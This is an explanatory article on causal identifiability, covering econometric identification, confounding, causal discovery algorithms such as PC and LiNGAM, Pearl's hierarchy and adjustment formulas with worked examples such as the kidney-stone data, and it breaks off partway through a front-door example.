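# Causal identifiability from observational data and from an agent's behaviour

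## What does it mean for a quantity to be identifiable?

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data, under a set of assumptions, when an unlimited supply of that data would be consistent with only one value of the quantity. The idea comes from econometrics and statistics, and is widely used in causal inference, the study of how to learn what causes what. For example, patients who take a medicine may recover more often because the medicine works, or because healthier people are the ones who take it. With more records of the same kind, researchers could measure the difference in recovery more precisely, but they still could not tell which explanation is right. A similar difficulty arises in inferring the goals or beliefs of an agent (a person, an animal or a program that makes choices) from its behaviour, since different goals can lead to the same choices.

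In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) collected more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification from econometrics alone. Lewbel held that the word has one meaning, that a quantity is identified when the observable population determines it uniquely.

### Three ingredients and a test

The definition needs a class of models, a map from each model to the data it would produce, and a quantity of interest that has a definite value in each model. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, call these the statistical universe, the observation mapping and the estimand mapping. A model here is a complete specification, with a number for every coefficient and every probability. Write P(M) for the data that model M produces and Q(M) for the value of the quantity in it. Then Q is identifiable if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ in the class,

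P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim use this form for causal questions, and Maclaren and Nicholson (2019) start from it in *What can be estimated?*. P(M) is usually the whole probability distribution of the observations, which an observer would know after infinitely many of them. Two models with the same P are called observationally equivalent, a term that goes back to *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950). That paper and work by Leonid Hurwicz from the same year together gave the first full statement of the general theory.

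Dufour and Hsiao (2007) give a small example in *Identification*. An observer sees draws from a normal distribution whose mean is the difference μ₁ − μ₂ of two unknown numbers. If the mean is −4, the pair (μ₁, μ₂) could be (0, 4), (1, 5) or infinitely many others, so the difference is identifiable but neither number is. If we also assume that μ₂ = 3μ₁, only (2, 6) fits. The assumption shrinks the class of models without changing the data. "Identifiable from the data" is therefore always short for "identifiable from the data under these assumptions", and Lewbel points out that even a pure experiment needs a model in this sense.

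A quantity is not identifiable if two models in the class produce the same data but give the quantity different values. No statistical method can overcome this. Proving identifiability is harder because the proof must cover every pair of models. A common approach is to write the quantity as a formula in the observable distribution, which Lewbel calls identification by construction. For example, the median of a continuous variable is the value θ at which F(θ) = 1/2, where F(w) is the probability of an observation no larger than w. If F is strictly increasing, this equation has only one solution, so two models with the same F must have the same median.

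### Supply, demand and the origin of the idea

*The evolution of identification questions* (Morgan, 2009) recounts how economists ran into the problem while trying to estimate how demand responds to price. In 1914 Henry Moore announced a "new type" of demand curve, for pig iron, that sloped upward, so buyers seemed to buy more when the price was higher. As Stock and Trebbi explain, Philip Wright replied in a review the next year that the curve could simply be the supply curve. If demand rises and falls while producers behave as before, every new pair of price and quantity lies on the same supply curve, so the data trace out that curve.

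Wright also saw why the mistake would matter to someone who acted on it. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he imagines pig iron producers trusting Moore's law and quadrupling their output, expecting prices to rise in proportion. Wright feared that Moore then "would not stand high as a prophet among producers of pig iron". The upward slope might describe past markets accurately and still be useless for predicting what happens when producers deliberately change their output.

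Working (1927) made the more general point, in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, that whether a fitted curve is closer to demand or to supply depends on which of the two varies more. In the 1940s Trygve Haavelmo developed what Aldrich (1994) describes as the first identification theory in econometrics for models with random terms. The word "identifiability" dates from *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949), whose main example is a refutation by two models.

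Take a market in which the price p and the quantity q settle each period where a demand line crosses a supply line. Leave out the constants and let the true equations be

q = −p + u (demand) and q = p + v (supply),

where u and v are random shifts that nobody observes. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as demand. With these slopes the forged demand equation is q = −p/3 + (2u + v)/3. The prankster also mixes the two in proportions of two fifths and three fifths and presents q = p/5 + (2u + 3v)/5 as supply. Every observation that satisfies the true equations satisfies the forged ones. The forged demand still slopes down and the forged supply still slopes up, so economic common sense raises no alarm either. No quantity of market data will expose the fraud, unless the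 economist knows something more about u and v, for example that they are independent of each other.

Further knowledge about the market can also make the demand curve identifiable. Suppose rainfall affects the supply of a crop but does not appear in the demand equation, and is independent of the random shifts. Any mixture of the demand and supply equations then contains rainfall, so it cannot be mistaken for the demand equation. The slope of the demand curve is the effect of rain on quantity divided by its effect on price. If each extra centimetre of rain raises the quantity by 2 and lowers the price by 2, the slope is −1. Rainfall does not help identify the supply equation, which already contains it and so has the same form as a mixture of the two.

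*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) gave a condition for local identifiability in any model with finitely many parameters. Local identifiability requires only that no other parameter value close to the true one produces the same distribution of data. Under mild conditions, this holds exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, and it is singular when some small change has no first-order effect.

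A one-parameter example shows where the condition applies and where it does not. Suppose the observations are normal with variance 1 and mean θ². The values θ = 2 and θ = −2 both give a mean of 4, so θ is not identifiable over the whole line. It is locally identifiable at 2, and the information there is positive (4θ² = 16). At θ = 0 the information is zero, although no other value of θ gives a mean of zero. The theorem does not apply at θ = 0 because the rank of the information matrix drops from 1 to 0 there, and the theorem requires the rank to be constant throughout a neighbourhood of the point, as the notes *Rothenberg (1971)* explain.

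### Causal models and a confounded effect

Researchers in causal inference now usually state their assumptions as a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and unobserved noise. A causal graph shows the same dependencies without the equations. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no cycles.

Suppose farmers spread an amount X of fertiliser and harvest a yield Y. Nobody records the soil quality U, which also affects the yield. Farmers may use more fertiliser on good soil, or less.

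```
          U   soil quality (not observed)
         / \
        v   v
        X → Y
fertiliser   yield
```

U is a confounder: a common cause of X and Y, which would make them correlated even if fertiliser did nothing. Measure every variable as a deviation from its average, scale X to have variance 1, and suppose the yield follows

Y = aX + U.

We want to know a, the effect of one more unit of fertiliser. Let c be the covariance between X and U. The least-squares line through the data has slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), which equals a + c. The slope gives only this sum, so a slope of 0.5 could be due entirely to the fertiliser (a = 0.5, c = 0) or not at all (a = 0, c = 0.5).

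The table fully specifies two models, with normally distributed noise throughout. N stands for everything other than soil that affects how much fertiliser a farmer uses.

| | Fertiliser works | Only soil matters |
|---|---|---|
| Effect a | 0.5 | 0 |
| Covariance c | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equation for X | X = N | X = 0.5U + N |
| Equation for Y | Y = 0.5X + U | Y = U |
| Variances of U and N | 0.75 and 1 | 1 and 0.75 |
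| Slope in the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average yield where farmers happen to use X = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average yield if someone sets X = 2 everywhere | 1 | 0 |

In both columns, X and Y have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and because all the variables are normal, the joint distribution of X and Y is also the same. So a is not identifiable. In fact, any number a fits the data exactly if U is defined as Y − aX. Without an assumption about how U relates to X, the observations do not rule out any value of the effect.

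The last two rows of the table show the difference between observing X = 2 and setting it. An intervention, written do(X = 2), sets X to 2 from outside and replaces the mechanism that normally determines it, which removes the arrow from U into X in the graph. If only soil matters, someone who comes across a field with X = 2 can infer that its soil is probably good, but someone who has spread that amount on every field cannot.

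Randomising X identifies a by making c zero. If a lottery decides how much fertiliser each field gets, the amount is unrelated to the soil, so the slope equals a. The experiment would give a slope of 0.5 if fertiliser works and 0 if only soil matters. When a coin flip decides whether the treatment is given or withheld, the average effect is the mean outcome of the treated minus that of the untreated. Lewbel points out that even then, experimenters routinely assume that certain measurement errors are absent, that no one drops out, and that one participant's treatment does not affect another participant.

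A researcher without a lottery could assume that c = 0, which would make a identifiable. But no data of this kind could count against the assumption, because a model with c = 0 and a equal to the observed slope fits whatever that slope is. Koopmans and Reiersol call an assumption observationally restrictive if it narrows the range of data that the models can produce, and only such an assumption can be tested statistically. Setting c to zero is not restrictive, so its support has to come from outside the data, from knowledge of how farmers decide. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against choosing a model for the sake of identifiability, calling this a matter of "scientific honesty". Their warning still applies because it is easy to make an untestable assumption that gives the desired answer.

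### Unlimited data and finite data

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows the distribution of the data exactly. Koopmans made this unrealistic assumption deliberately, to separate the errors that come from a finite sample from the limits that remain with an infinite one. If a is not identifiable, a larger sample only makes the estimate of a + c more precise. Even if a is identifiable, estimating it accurately still requires a large enough sample and a good enough method.

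Researchers disagree about how far identifiability goes towards successful estimation. Dufour and Hsiao think that in most practical cases it can be treated as equivalent to the existence of a consistent estimator, one that converges to the true value as data accumulate. Maclaren and Nicholson think the causal literature relies on this equivalence too readily, because the formula that gives the quantity from the distribution may be discontinuous, in which case a tiny error in the distribution can produce a huge error in the answer.

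The mean of a variable, for example, is identifiable because the distribution determines it. But suppose a variable equals 0 except for one chance in a billion that it equals a trillion. Its mean is 1,000, yet a sample of a million draws will almost certainly contain only zeros, just as if the variable were always 0. Maclaren and Nicholson cite a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage that the mean is impossible to estimate in this sense. Restricting the class of models, for example by capping how large the variable can be, solves the problem. Maclaren and Nicholson's criticism therefore applies most strongly to causal results that are claimed to hold for functions of any shape, and much less to a linear model with a few coefficients.

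### Weaker forms of identifiability

A model often can't be identified in full, but sometimes one feature of it can. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on this year's and last year's income, and the supply equation contains no variable that is missing from the demand equation. The effect of price on demand is then unidentifiable, but the ratio between the effects of the two incomes is identifiable, because it is the same in every combination of the two equations that could pass for the demand equation.

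In other cases the ambiguity is harmless. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe a robot that learns about a table with a red block and a blue block. One learned model may store the red block in slot 1 and the blue block in slot 2, and another may do the reverse. If the rest of each model is arranged to match, the two give the same predictions and decisions, so it would be pointless to require that the data distinguish them. Identifiability up to an equivalence requires only that any two models with the same data be equivalent in a sense fixed beforehand, such as "the same apart from the numbering of the slots". If that sense is too broad, identifiability is easy to prove but of little use, because equivalent models may differ on what the user needs to know.

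Partial identification means that the data and assumptions narrow the quantity to a set of values, but not to a single value. In the fertiliser example, where the slope is 0.5, if an agronomist can vouch that c lies between 0 and 0.2, then a lies between 0.3 and 0.5. More data of the same kind will not narrow this range, but the range is enough to establish that fertiliser helps, which is sufficient for many decisions.

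A generic result holds for almost all parameter values, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero, like a single point on a line. The rainfall argument is generic because it works whenever rain affects supply, however slightly. It fails if the effect is exactly zero, because the formula for the slope then becomes zero divided by zero. Koopmans and Reiersol showed that the observable distribution determines whether the true model is an exception, so a researcher can in principle test for it, here by checking whether price and quantity move with rain at all. Exceptions of measure zero can still be common in practice, because effects of exactly zero are common. Near-exceptions are also a problem. When rain has only a faint effect on supply, the slope is a ratio of two tiny numbers, and small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimate. Dufour and Hsiao call this weak identification.

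Approximate identifiability has no equally standard definition. A natural definition requires models that produce nearly the same data to have nearly the same value of the quantity, with an explicit bound on how much the value can differ for a given difference in the data. This is close to the stability condition that Maclaren and Nicholson want to add to the definition of identifiability. The variable with the rare enormous value fails it. The assumptions can also be approximate. If c is known only to lie within 0.05 of zero, the slope gives a to within 0.05.

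### Policies, rewards and regret

Questions about agents use the same definition but need a few more terms. A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the available actions, and its transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next state for every current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a reward, a number for each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total reward over time. Utility is a similar number that the agent tries to maximize, but it is assigned to a whole outcome. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

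In the example from Kori and Russo, the robot can push the red block towards a goal region. Suppose that a push gets the block there with probability 0.9 and that the block never moves by itself. The robot has one turn and receives a reward of 1 if the block ends up in the goal. A policy of always pushing earns 0.9 on average, while one that pushes in two trials out of three earns 0.6. The second policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy in the same environment, is 0.3. Zero regret means optimal behaviour, and a small regret is the usual way to describe an agent that is competent but not perfect.

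A world model is a description of the environment good enough to predict the results of actions, such as a correct table of transition probabilities. Logs of past behaviour are not always enough to recover one, because they can be confounded, as in the fertiliser fields. An operator may have told the robot to push only when the table was dry, and dryness may itself affect how far the block slides. Kori and Russo give conditions under which the logged frequency of a next state after an action equals its probability under do(action). Each action must have had some chance of occurring in that state, and either the actions were random or no unmeasured common cause links action and outcome once the state is known. A shift is a change in one mechanism of the environment between two settings while the others stay the same, as when someone later waxes the table and the success rate falls to 0.6.

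When an observer sees only the policy, each model in the class combines an environment and a reward, the data are the agent's choices, and the quantity of interest may belong to either the environment or the reward. The two-model test still applies. A robot that maximises its reward will push the block whether the probability of success is 0.9 or 0.6, since doing nothing earns zero, so the probability cannot be identified from its choice to push. Doubling the reward would not change that choice either.

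## How much causal structure does observational data reveal?

Suppose a survey records whether each person exercises regularly (X = 1 if so) and whether they sleep well (Y = 1 if so). Half the people exercise. Of those, 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of the rest:

P(X = 1) = 0.5, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8, P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2.

Exercise may improve sleep, or good sleep may give people the energy to exercise. Or something missing from the survey, such as working hours, may affect both. The table gives one model of each kind.

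| Graph | How the values arise | Share who sleep well if everyone has to exercise, P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | A coin toss sets X, and Y matches X with probability 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y → X | A coin toss sets Y, and X matches Y with probability 0.8 | 0.5 |
| X ← U → Y | With probability 0.6 a single hidden toss sets both, and otherwise each has its own toss | 0.5 |

All three models produce the same data. X and Y are both 1 for 40% of people and both 0 for another 40%, and the two mixed combinations account for 10% each. But making everyone exercise would raise the share of good sleepers from 50% to 80% under the first model and would not change it under the other two, so the effect of exercise is not identifiable from this survey.

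*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) explains that any table of two categorical variables fits both causal directions. A model in which X causes Y can draw X from its observed frequencies, then draw Y from its observed frequencies among people with that value of X. Swapping X and Y gives the reverse model.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A third variable can help, because different graphs can imply different independences. Suppose X and Y each have a link to Z but not to each other. The links can form a chain, a fork or a collider:

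```
chain       X → Z → Y
fork        X ← Z → Y
collider    X → Z ← Y
```

In a chain or a fork, X and Y are generally correlated, but they are independent among cases with the same value of Z. If exercise improves sleep only by making people tired at bedtime, then people who exercise will sleep no better than equally tired people who don't.

In a collider, X and Y are independent but become dependent once Z is known. For example, suppose a bell rings whenever two fair coins match. Seeing the first coin alone doesn't help predict the second, but someone who also hears the bell knows how the second one landed. Learning about an effect of Z, such as a dog barking at the bell, also makes the coins dependent.

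The rule for larger graphs is d-separation. A set S of variables blocks a path between X and Y if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them. X and Y are then independent given S, provided the data satisfy the Markov condition, which *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (Blondel, 2023) defines as each variable being independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. Acyclic models with independent noise terms satisfy this condition.

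Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two graphs have the same adjacencies if they link the same pairs of variables, whatever the direction of the arrows. A collider X → Z ← Y is unshielded if X and Y are not linked. Graphs that match in both respects are called Markov equivalent, and they can't be distinguished by independences alone. Of the four ways to direct the links in X – Z – Y, the three without a collider are equivalent to one another but not to the collider. With only two variables there can be no collider, so independences can't determine which way the arrow points.

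Markov equivalent graphs can imply different causal effects. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) compares the chain X → Z → Y with its reverse, X ← Z ← Y. Suppose a coin toss sets the first variable in each chain, and each later variable matches its predecessor with probability 0.9. Both chains then produce the same distribution. Intervening to set X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but only 0.5 in the second, where X does not affect Y. A researcher who knew which graph was correct could compute the effect from the observations, but the observations alone cannot show which one is correct.

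### The PC algorithm and its assumptions

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, applies the result of Verma and Pearl in three steps.

1. Start with a link between every pair of variables. Remove the link if some set of other variables (possibly the empty set) makes the pair independent, and record that set.
2. Take each unlinked pair with a common neighbour. If the neighbour is not in the recorded set, make it a collider.
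3. Direct any remaining link that would create a new unshielded collider or a cycle if it pointed the other way.

For example, four variables could record whether a car's battery is flat (A), its tank is empty (B), it fails to start (C) and its driver is late for work (D). If A and B are independent, and D is independent of both given C, step 1 leaves the links A – C, B – C and C – D. The recorded set for A and B is empty, so it does not contain C, and step 2 gives A → C ← B. In step 3, an arrow from D to C would create a new collider between A and D, so the last link must be C → D. The algorithm has recovered every arrow without an experiment. In other cases some links stay undirected, as in the chain above.

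PC relies on faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Effects that cancel each other violate it. Suppose exercise X makes people eat more, so that food intake is Z = 2X + N, and weight is Y = Z − 2X + M, where N and M are independent noise. Then Y = N + M, so weight is independent of exercise even though exercise affects it directly. PC removes the link between X and Y before conditioning on Z, and then concludes that X → Z ← Y. A doctor who trusted this graph would expect a diet to have no effect on weight, but eating one unit less lowers weight by one unit.

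Verma and Pearl cite work by Spirtes and colleagues showing that, under reasonable assumptions, such exact cancellation has measure zero. But near-cancellation matters too, and Ni points out that guarantees for finite samples often require the relevant associations to be at least a certain distance from zero. Some systems also exist to produce cancellation, such as a good thermostat, which keeps the room temperature almost independent of the weather.

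PC also assumes that no two recorded variables share a hidden common cause. Without this assumption, the arrow from the flat battery to the failed start is uncertain, because a hidden common cause, such as a cold night, would imply the same independences. The arrow C → D can still be inferred if faithfulness holds. If D caused C, or if the two had a hidden common cause, C would be a collider between A and D, which would make A and D dependent given C. The FCI algorithm extends this reasoning to general graphs. It marks the causal relations that hold in every graph that fits the independences, with or without hidden causes, and leaves the rest undetermined.

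Hidden causes can also distort the estimated size of an effect without changing the pattern of independences. In an example from Ni, a hidden variable affects the first two variables of a chain. The first and third are still independent given the second, but the slope between the first two combines the causal effect with the confounding, as in the fertiliser example.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

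Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is observation, such as observing that X = 2, and the second is intervention, such as setting X to 2. The third is counterfactuals, which are about what would have happened in a particular case if X had been different, given what did happen. For example, someone whose headache went away after they took an aspirin may wonder whether it would have gone away without it.

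The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, states that the answers to all questions at one level almost never determine the answers to all questions at a higher level. It covers all acyclic structural causal models with a given finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many values, and it allows hidden common causes. A higher level collapses to a lower one, relative to a true model, if every model that agrees with the true one on all lower-level questions also agrees with it on all higher-level questions. The theorem shows that the models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, meaning zero volume, under a suitable encoding that counts two models as one if they agree at all three levels.

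The "almost" applies only to the upper two levels, interventions and counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues show that intervention never collapses to observation, because for every model there is another that produces the same observational data but differs on some intervention. Counterfactuals do collapse to interventions in special cases. If a coin toss sets X and Y always copies X, experiments show that Y follows X in every case, which settles the counterfactuals too. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that any fully deterministic model is such a case.

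Experiments usually do not determine counterfactuals. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a treatment X, and a second, unobserved fair coin U represents everything else about the patient. In one model, recovery Y equals U, and in the other, Y = X xor U, which equals 1 when X and U differ.

| Hidden coin U | Y = U: untreated, treated | Y = X xor U: untreated, treated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
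| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In both models half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated, so a trial of any size would show an average effect of zero. The treatment changes nobody's outcome under the first model, but under the second it changes everyone's, curing half the patients and preventing the recovery of the other half. If a treated patient did not recover, it is certain that without treatment they would still not have recovered under the first model and would have recovered under the second. No experiment can distinguish the two models, because no one can go back and withhold the treatment from the same patient.

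PC's success with the car is consistent with the theorem, which compares the true model with every other model that has the same observed variables, including models with hidden causes or cancelling effects. Discovery methods such as PC exclude some of these models by assumption, and their conclusions depend on that assumption.

### Finding the direction from the noise

Data on two variables can reveal the direction of the arrow between them if we assume something about the form of the mechanism. Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (LiNGAM), assume linear effects, no cycles, no hidden common causes, and independent noise terms that are not normally distributed (Gaussian). Under these assumptions, the full graph and all its coefficients are identifiable, even without the faithfulness assumption.

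For example, let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + N, where N is independent of X and also uniform between −1 and 1. The least-squares line for Y given X has slope 1 and leaves the remainder N, which is independent of X. The line for X given Y has slope 1/2 and leaves the remainder X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2, which is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. This remainder is 0 when Y = 2, because X and N must then both be 1, but it can be anything from −1 to 1 when Y = 0. No linear model from Y to X with independent noise fits the data, so the arrow must run from X to Y.

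If X and N were normal with equal variances, (X − N)/2 and X + N would be independent, and both directions would fit perfectly. Ni traces the difference to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which states that if two sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be normal. In a finite sample, noise that is close to normal gives little information about direction.

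Hidden common causes and measurement error also undermine LiNGAM, although they can often be detected because they make the remainders dependent in both directions. LiNGAM's assumptions therefore restrict the possible data, which makes them testable in the sense of Koopmans and Reiersol. But passing the test does not prove the assumptions, and Shimizu and colleagues write that controlled experiments are the only way to verify a causal model.

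Nonlinear relationships can also reveal the causal direction, as Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008) showed in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*. They assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, Y = f(X) + N. Suppose Y = X² plus a little noise. The spread of Y around the curve is the same at every value of X. But the spread of X changes with Y, since X is close to 0 when Y is near 0 and close to either 2 or −2 when Y is near 4. X therefore can't be written as a function of Y plus independent noise. According to *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016), the argument works for all but a very small set of nonlinear functions, even when the noise is normal. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) extended it to whole graphs under mild conditions in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*.

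The argument assumes that the size of the noise does not depend on the cause. If spending varies more among people with high incomes, for example, a model with additive noise may fit in neither direction. A poorly fitted curve also leaves residuals that depend on the cause, even in the true direction. Ni describes extensions that allow the noise to grow with the cause, but they require a different assumption about the form of the noise.

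Another approach assumes that all the noise terms have the same variance. In a linear model, a variable with no causes then has the smallest variance, because every other variable also gets variance from its causes. But changing a measurement from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000 without changing any causal relation, so the assumption makes sense only if the variables are measured in comparable units.

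None of these arguments settles the case of exercise and sleep. Ni warns that some restrictions are informative when variables have several categories but useless when they have only two.

### Interventions

Experiments can show whether exercise affects sleep, sleep affects exercise, or a hidden common cause affects both. If researchers randomise exercise, the groups will sleep differently only if exercise affects sleep. If they sleep equally well, researchers can randomise sleep quality, perhaps by improving the bedrooms of a random half of the participants. Good sleepers will then exercise more often only if sleep affects exercise. If neither experiment shows a difference, the hidden common cause is the remaining explanation.

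Interventions help reveal causal structure because they change one mechanism and leave the others unchanged. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) represents an intervention on Z as an extra variable I with an arrow into Z, and applies Verma and Pearl's rule to the enlarged graph. If X causes Z, the enlarged graph contains the collider I → Z ← X, and the intervention does not affect X. If Z causes X, the graph contains the chain I → Z → X, and the intervention changes X. The same reasoning applies to unplanned changes, and an agent's adjustments to them can also be informative.

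Experiments can mislead if they have side effects. For example, an exercise programme that also gets people outdoors may improve sleep through daylight. Experiments can also be uninformative if they target the wrong variable. In an example from Blondel, each of four candidate graphs predicts a different result when an experimenter sets two variables at once. Setting only one of the two gives two distinct predictions, so two candidates always remain.

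### How well discovery works in practice

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and a smaller set of real datasets. Its main score, F1, is 1 if a method finds every arrow in the right direction and adds no false ones, and 0 if it finds none. On the largest family of simulations, with observational data only, PC averaged 0.31, LiNGAM 0.21, and a control that regresses the variables on one another in random order 0.28. However, the graphs from PC and LiNGAM needed about half as many corrections as the control's to match the true graph. F1 also penalizes PC, which by design leaves some arrows undirected.

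LiNGAM did relatively well where the mechanisms were linear, as the theory predicts. But correct assumptions are not enough when estimation is hard. In *CausalProfiler* (2025), a version of LiNGAM beat PC in one simulated setting and did much worse in a harder one, although the mechanisms were linear in both. Larger samples help only up to a point. In Li and colleagues' tests on 30-variable systems, most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 rows of data, and scores levelled off after 2,000.

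FoundCause, a neural network pretrained on many causal systems, scored best on simulated observational data, with averages of 0.52 to 0.63 across three families of simulations. On 13 real datasets, its score fell to 0.21. The best method on these was CDFM, another pretrained network, which averaged 0.39. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference graphs, which come from experts or earlier experiments and have not been independently verified.

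The Tübingen cause–effect pairs are a simpler test on real data, in which a method only has to identify which of two variables is the cause. *FoundCause* (2026) reports that two specialised methods, SLOPPY and HECI, each got 60.3% of the pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. Their scores rise to 69.8% and 68.9% when the pairs are weighted as the benchmark specifies.

Li and colleagues also tested seven real datasets that include interventions. The best average score on these was 0.46. Adding the interventional rows to the observational ones improved four methods, made almost no difference to two and made one worse.

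## When can the effect of an action be computed without taking it?

Suppose researchers know the causal graph but have only observational data. They do not know the equations behind the arrows, and some variables may be hidden. Whether they can compute the effect of setting X on Y, which is the distribution P(y | do(x)), then depends on the graph. To be identifiable, this effect need only be the same in every model that has this graph and produces the same observational distribution.

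### Adjusting for what determined the treatment

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stone through a small puncture. Each group had 350 patients, and a treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. *Confounding*, a post on Léon Bottou's website, gives the results by stone size.

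| | A: open surgery | B: keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than the other treatment for both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It arose because doctors tried to reserve open surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Three quarters of the patients who had open surgery had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who had the other treatment.

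Let Z be stone size, X the treatment and Y success, with arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the effect of X by asking what stays the same when someone sets X from outside. Setting X removes the arrow from Z to X. It does not change how common each stone size is, P(z), or how often a given treatment succeeds on a given size of stone, P(y | x, z). With the arrow gone, treatment and stone size are independent, so the patients who receive treatment x have the same mix of stone sizes as everyone else. Averaging the success rates over that mix gives the adjustment formula:

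P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The raw success rate P(y | x) is an average of the same numbers with different weights, P(z | x), which are the stone sizes among the patients who happened to get treatment x. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%), so the formula gives

- A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

Open surgery for everyone would succeed in about 83% of cases and keyhole surgery for everyone in about 78%, even though keyhole surgery has the higher success rate in the raw totals. A hospital that trusted those totals and gave everyone keyhole surgery would, in the words of *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), "experience disappointing results". From the same numbers, we can compute that using keyhole surgery for small stones and open surgery for large ones would succeed in 80%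 of cases (0.867 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49) and spare about half the patients a major operation.

In larger graphs, the back-door criterion helps researchers choose which variables to adjust for. Confounding arises along back-door paths, which are paths from X to Y that begin with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. A set of variables satisfies the criterion if it blocks every back-door path from X to Y and contains no descendant of X. The adjustment formula then holds. The direct causes of X always satisfy the criterion, but researchers can often adjust for other variables instead. For example, suppose doctors chose the treatment based on the patient's pain, which depended on stone size, and nobody recorded the pain. Adjusting for stone size would still block the back-door path.

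The ban on adjusting for descendants of X matters because doing so can introduce an error. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell discuss a drug that works partly by changing blood pressure, which the researchers measure at the end of the study. Suppose the rows of the kidney-stone table were two ranges of blood pressure after treatment, with all the numbers unchanged. The arrow would then run from X to Z, and there would be no back-door path. The raw totals would give the correct effect, and B would be the better treatment by 83% to 78%, whereas A is better if the arrow runs from Z to X.

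The back-door criterion is sufficient but not necessary for the adjustment formula to hold. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, restate a necessary and sufficient condition due to Ilya Shpitser. The adjustment set must block every path from X to Y except the directed ones, which follow the arrows from X to Y. It must also exclude every variable that comes after X on a directed path, and every descendant of such a variable. The set may therefore include some descendants of X, such as the length of the surgeon's report if it has no bearing on recovery.

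The formula also needs data for every combination of values in it. If doctors had never used keyhole surgery on large stones, there would be no success rate to enter for that case. Identifiability theorems usually rule this out by assuming that every combination has a positive probability.

### Following the effect through an intermediate variable

Adjustment is impossible if the confounder is hidden and no recorded variable blocks its path, but the effect can sometimes be computed another way. Suppose people who take vitamin tablets (X = 1) are more likely than others to stay well through the winter (Y = 1). Robust people may be more likely both to take the tablets and to stay well, but nobody has recorded robustness (U). A blood test shows whether each person has an adequate level of the vitamin (Z = 1). Assume that the tablets affect health only through this level, and that robustness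 does not directly affect the level.

```
X → Z → Y
X ← U → Y      (U not observed)
```

The data look like this, with half the people taking the tablets:

| | Take tablets | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an adequate level | 80% | 30% |
| Share who stay well, if the level is adequate | 72% | 48% |
| Share who stay well, if the level is low | 52% | 28% |

Overall, 68% of people who take the tablets stay well, compared with 34% of those who don't. To find how much of this difference the tablets cause, we can work out the tablets' effect on the vitamin level and the level's effect on health, then combine the two.

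The only back-door path from X to Z, X ← U → Y ← Z, is already blocked by the collider at Y, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x). Taking tablets raises the chance of an adequate level from 0.3 to 0.8.

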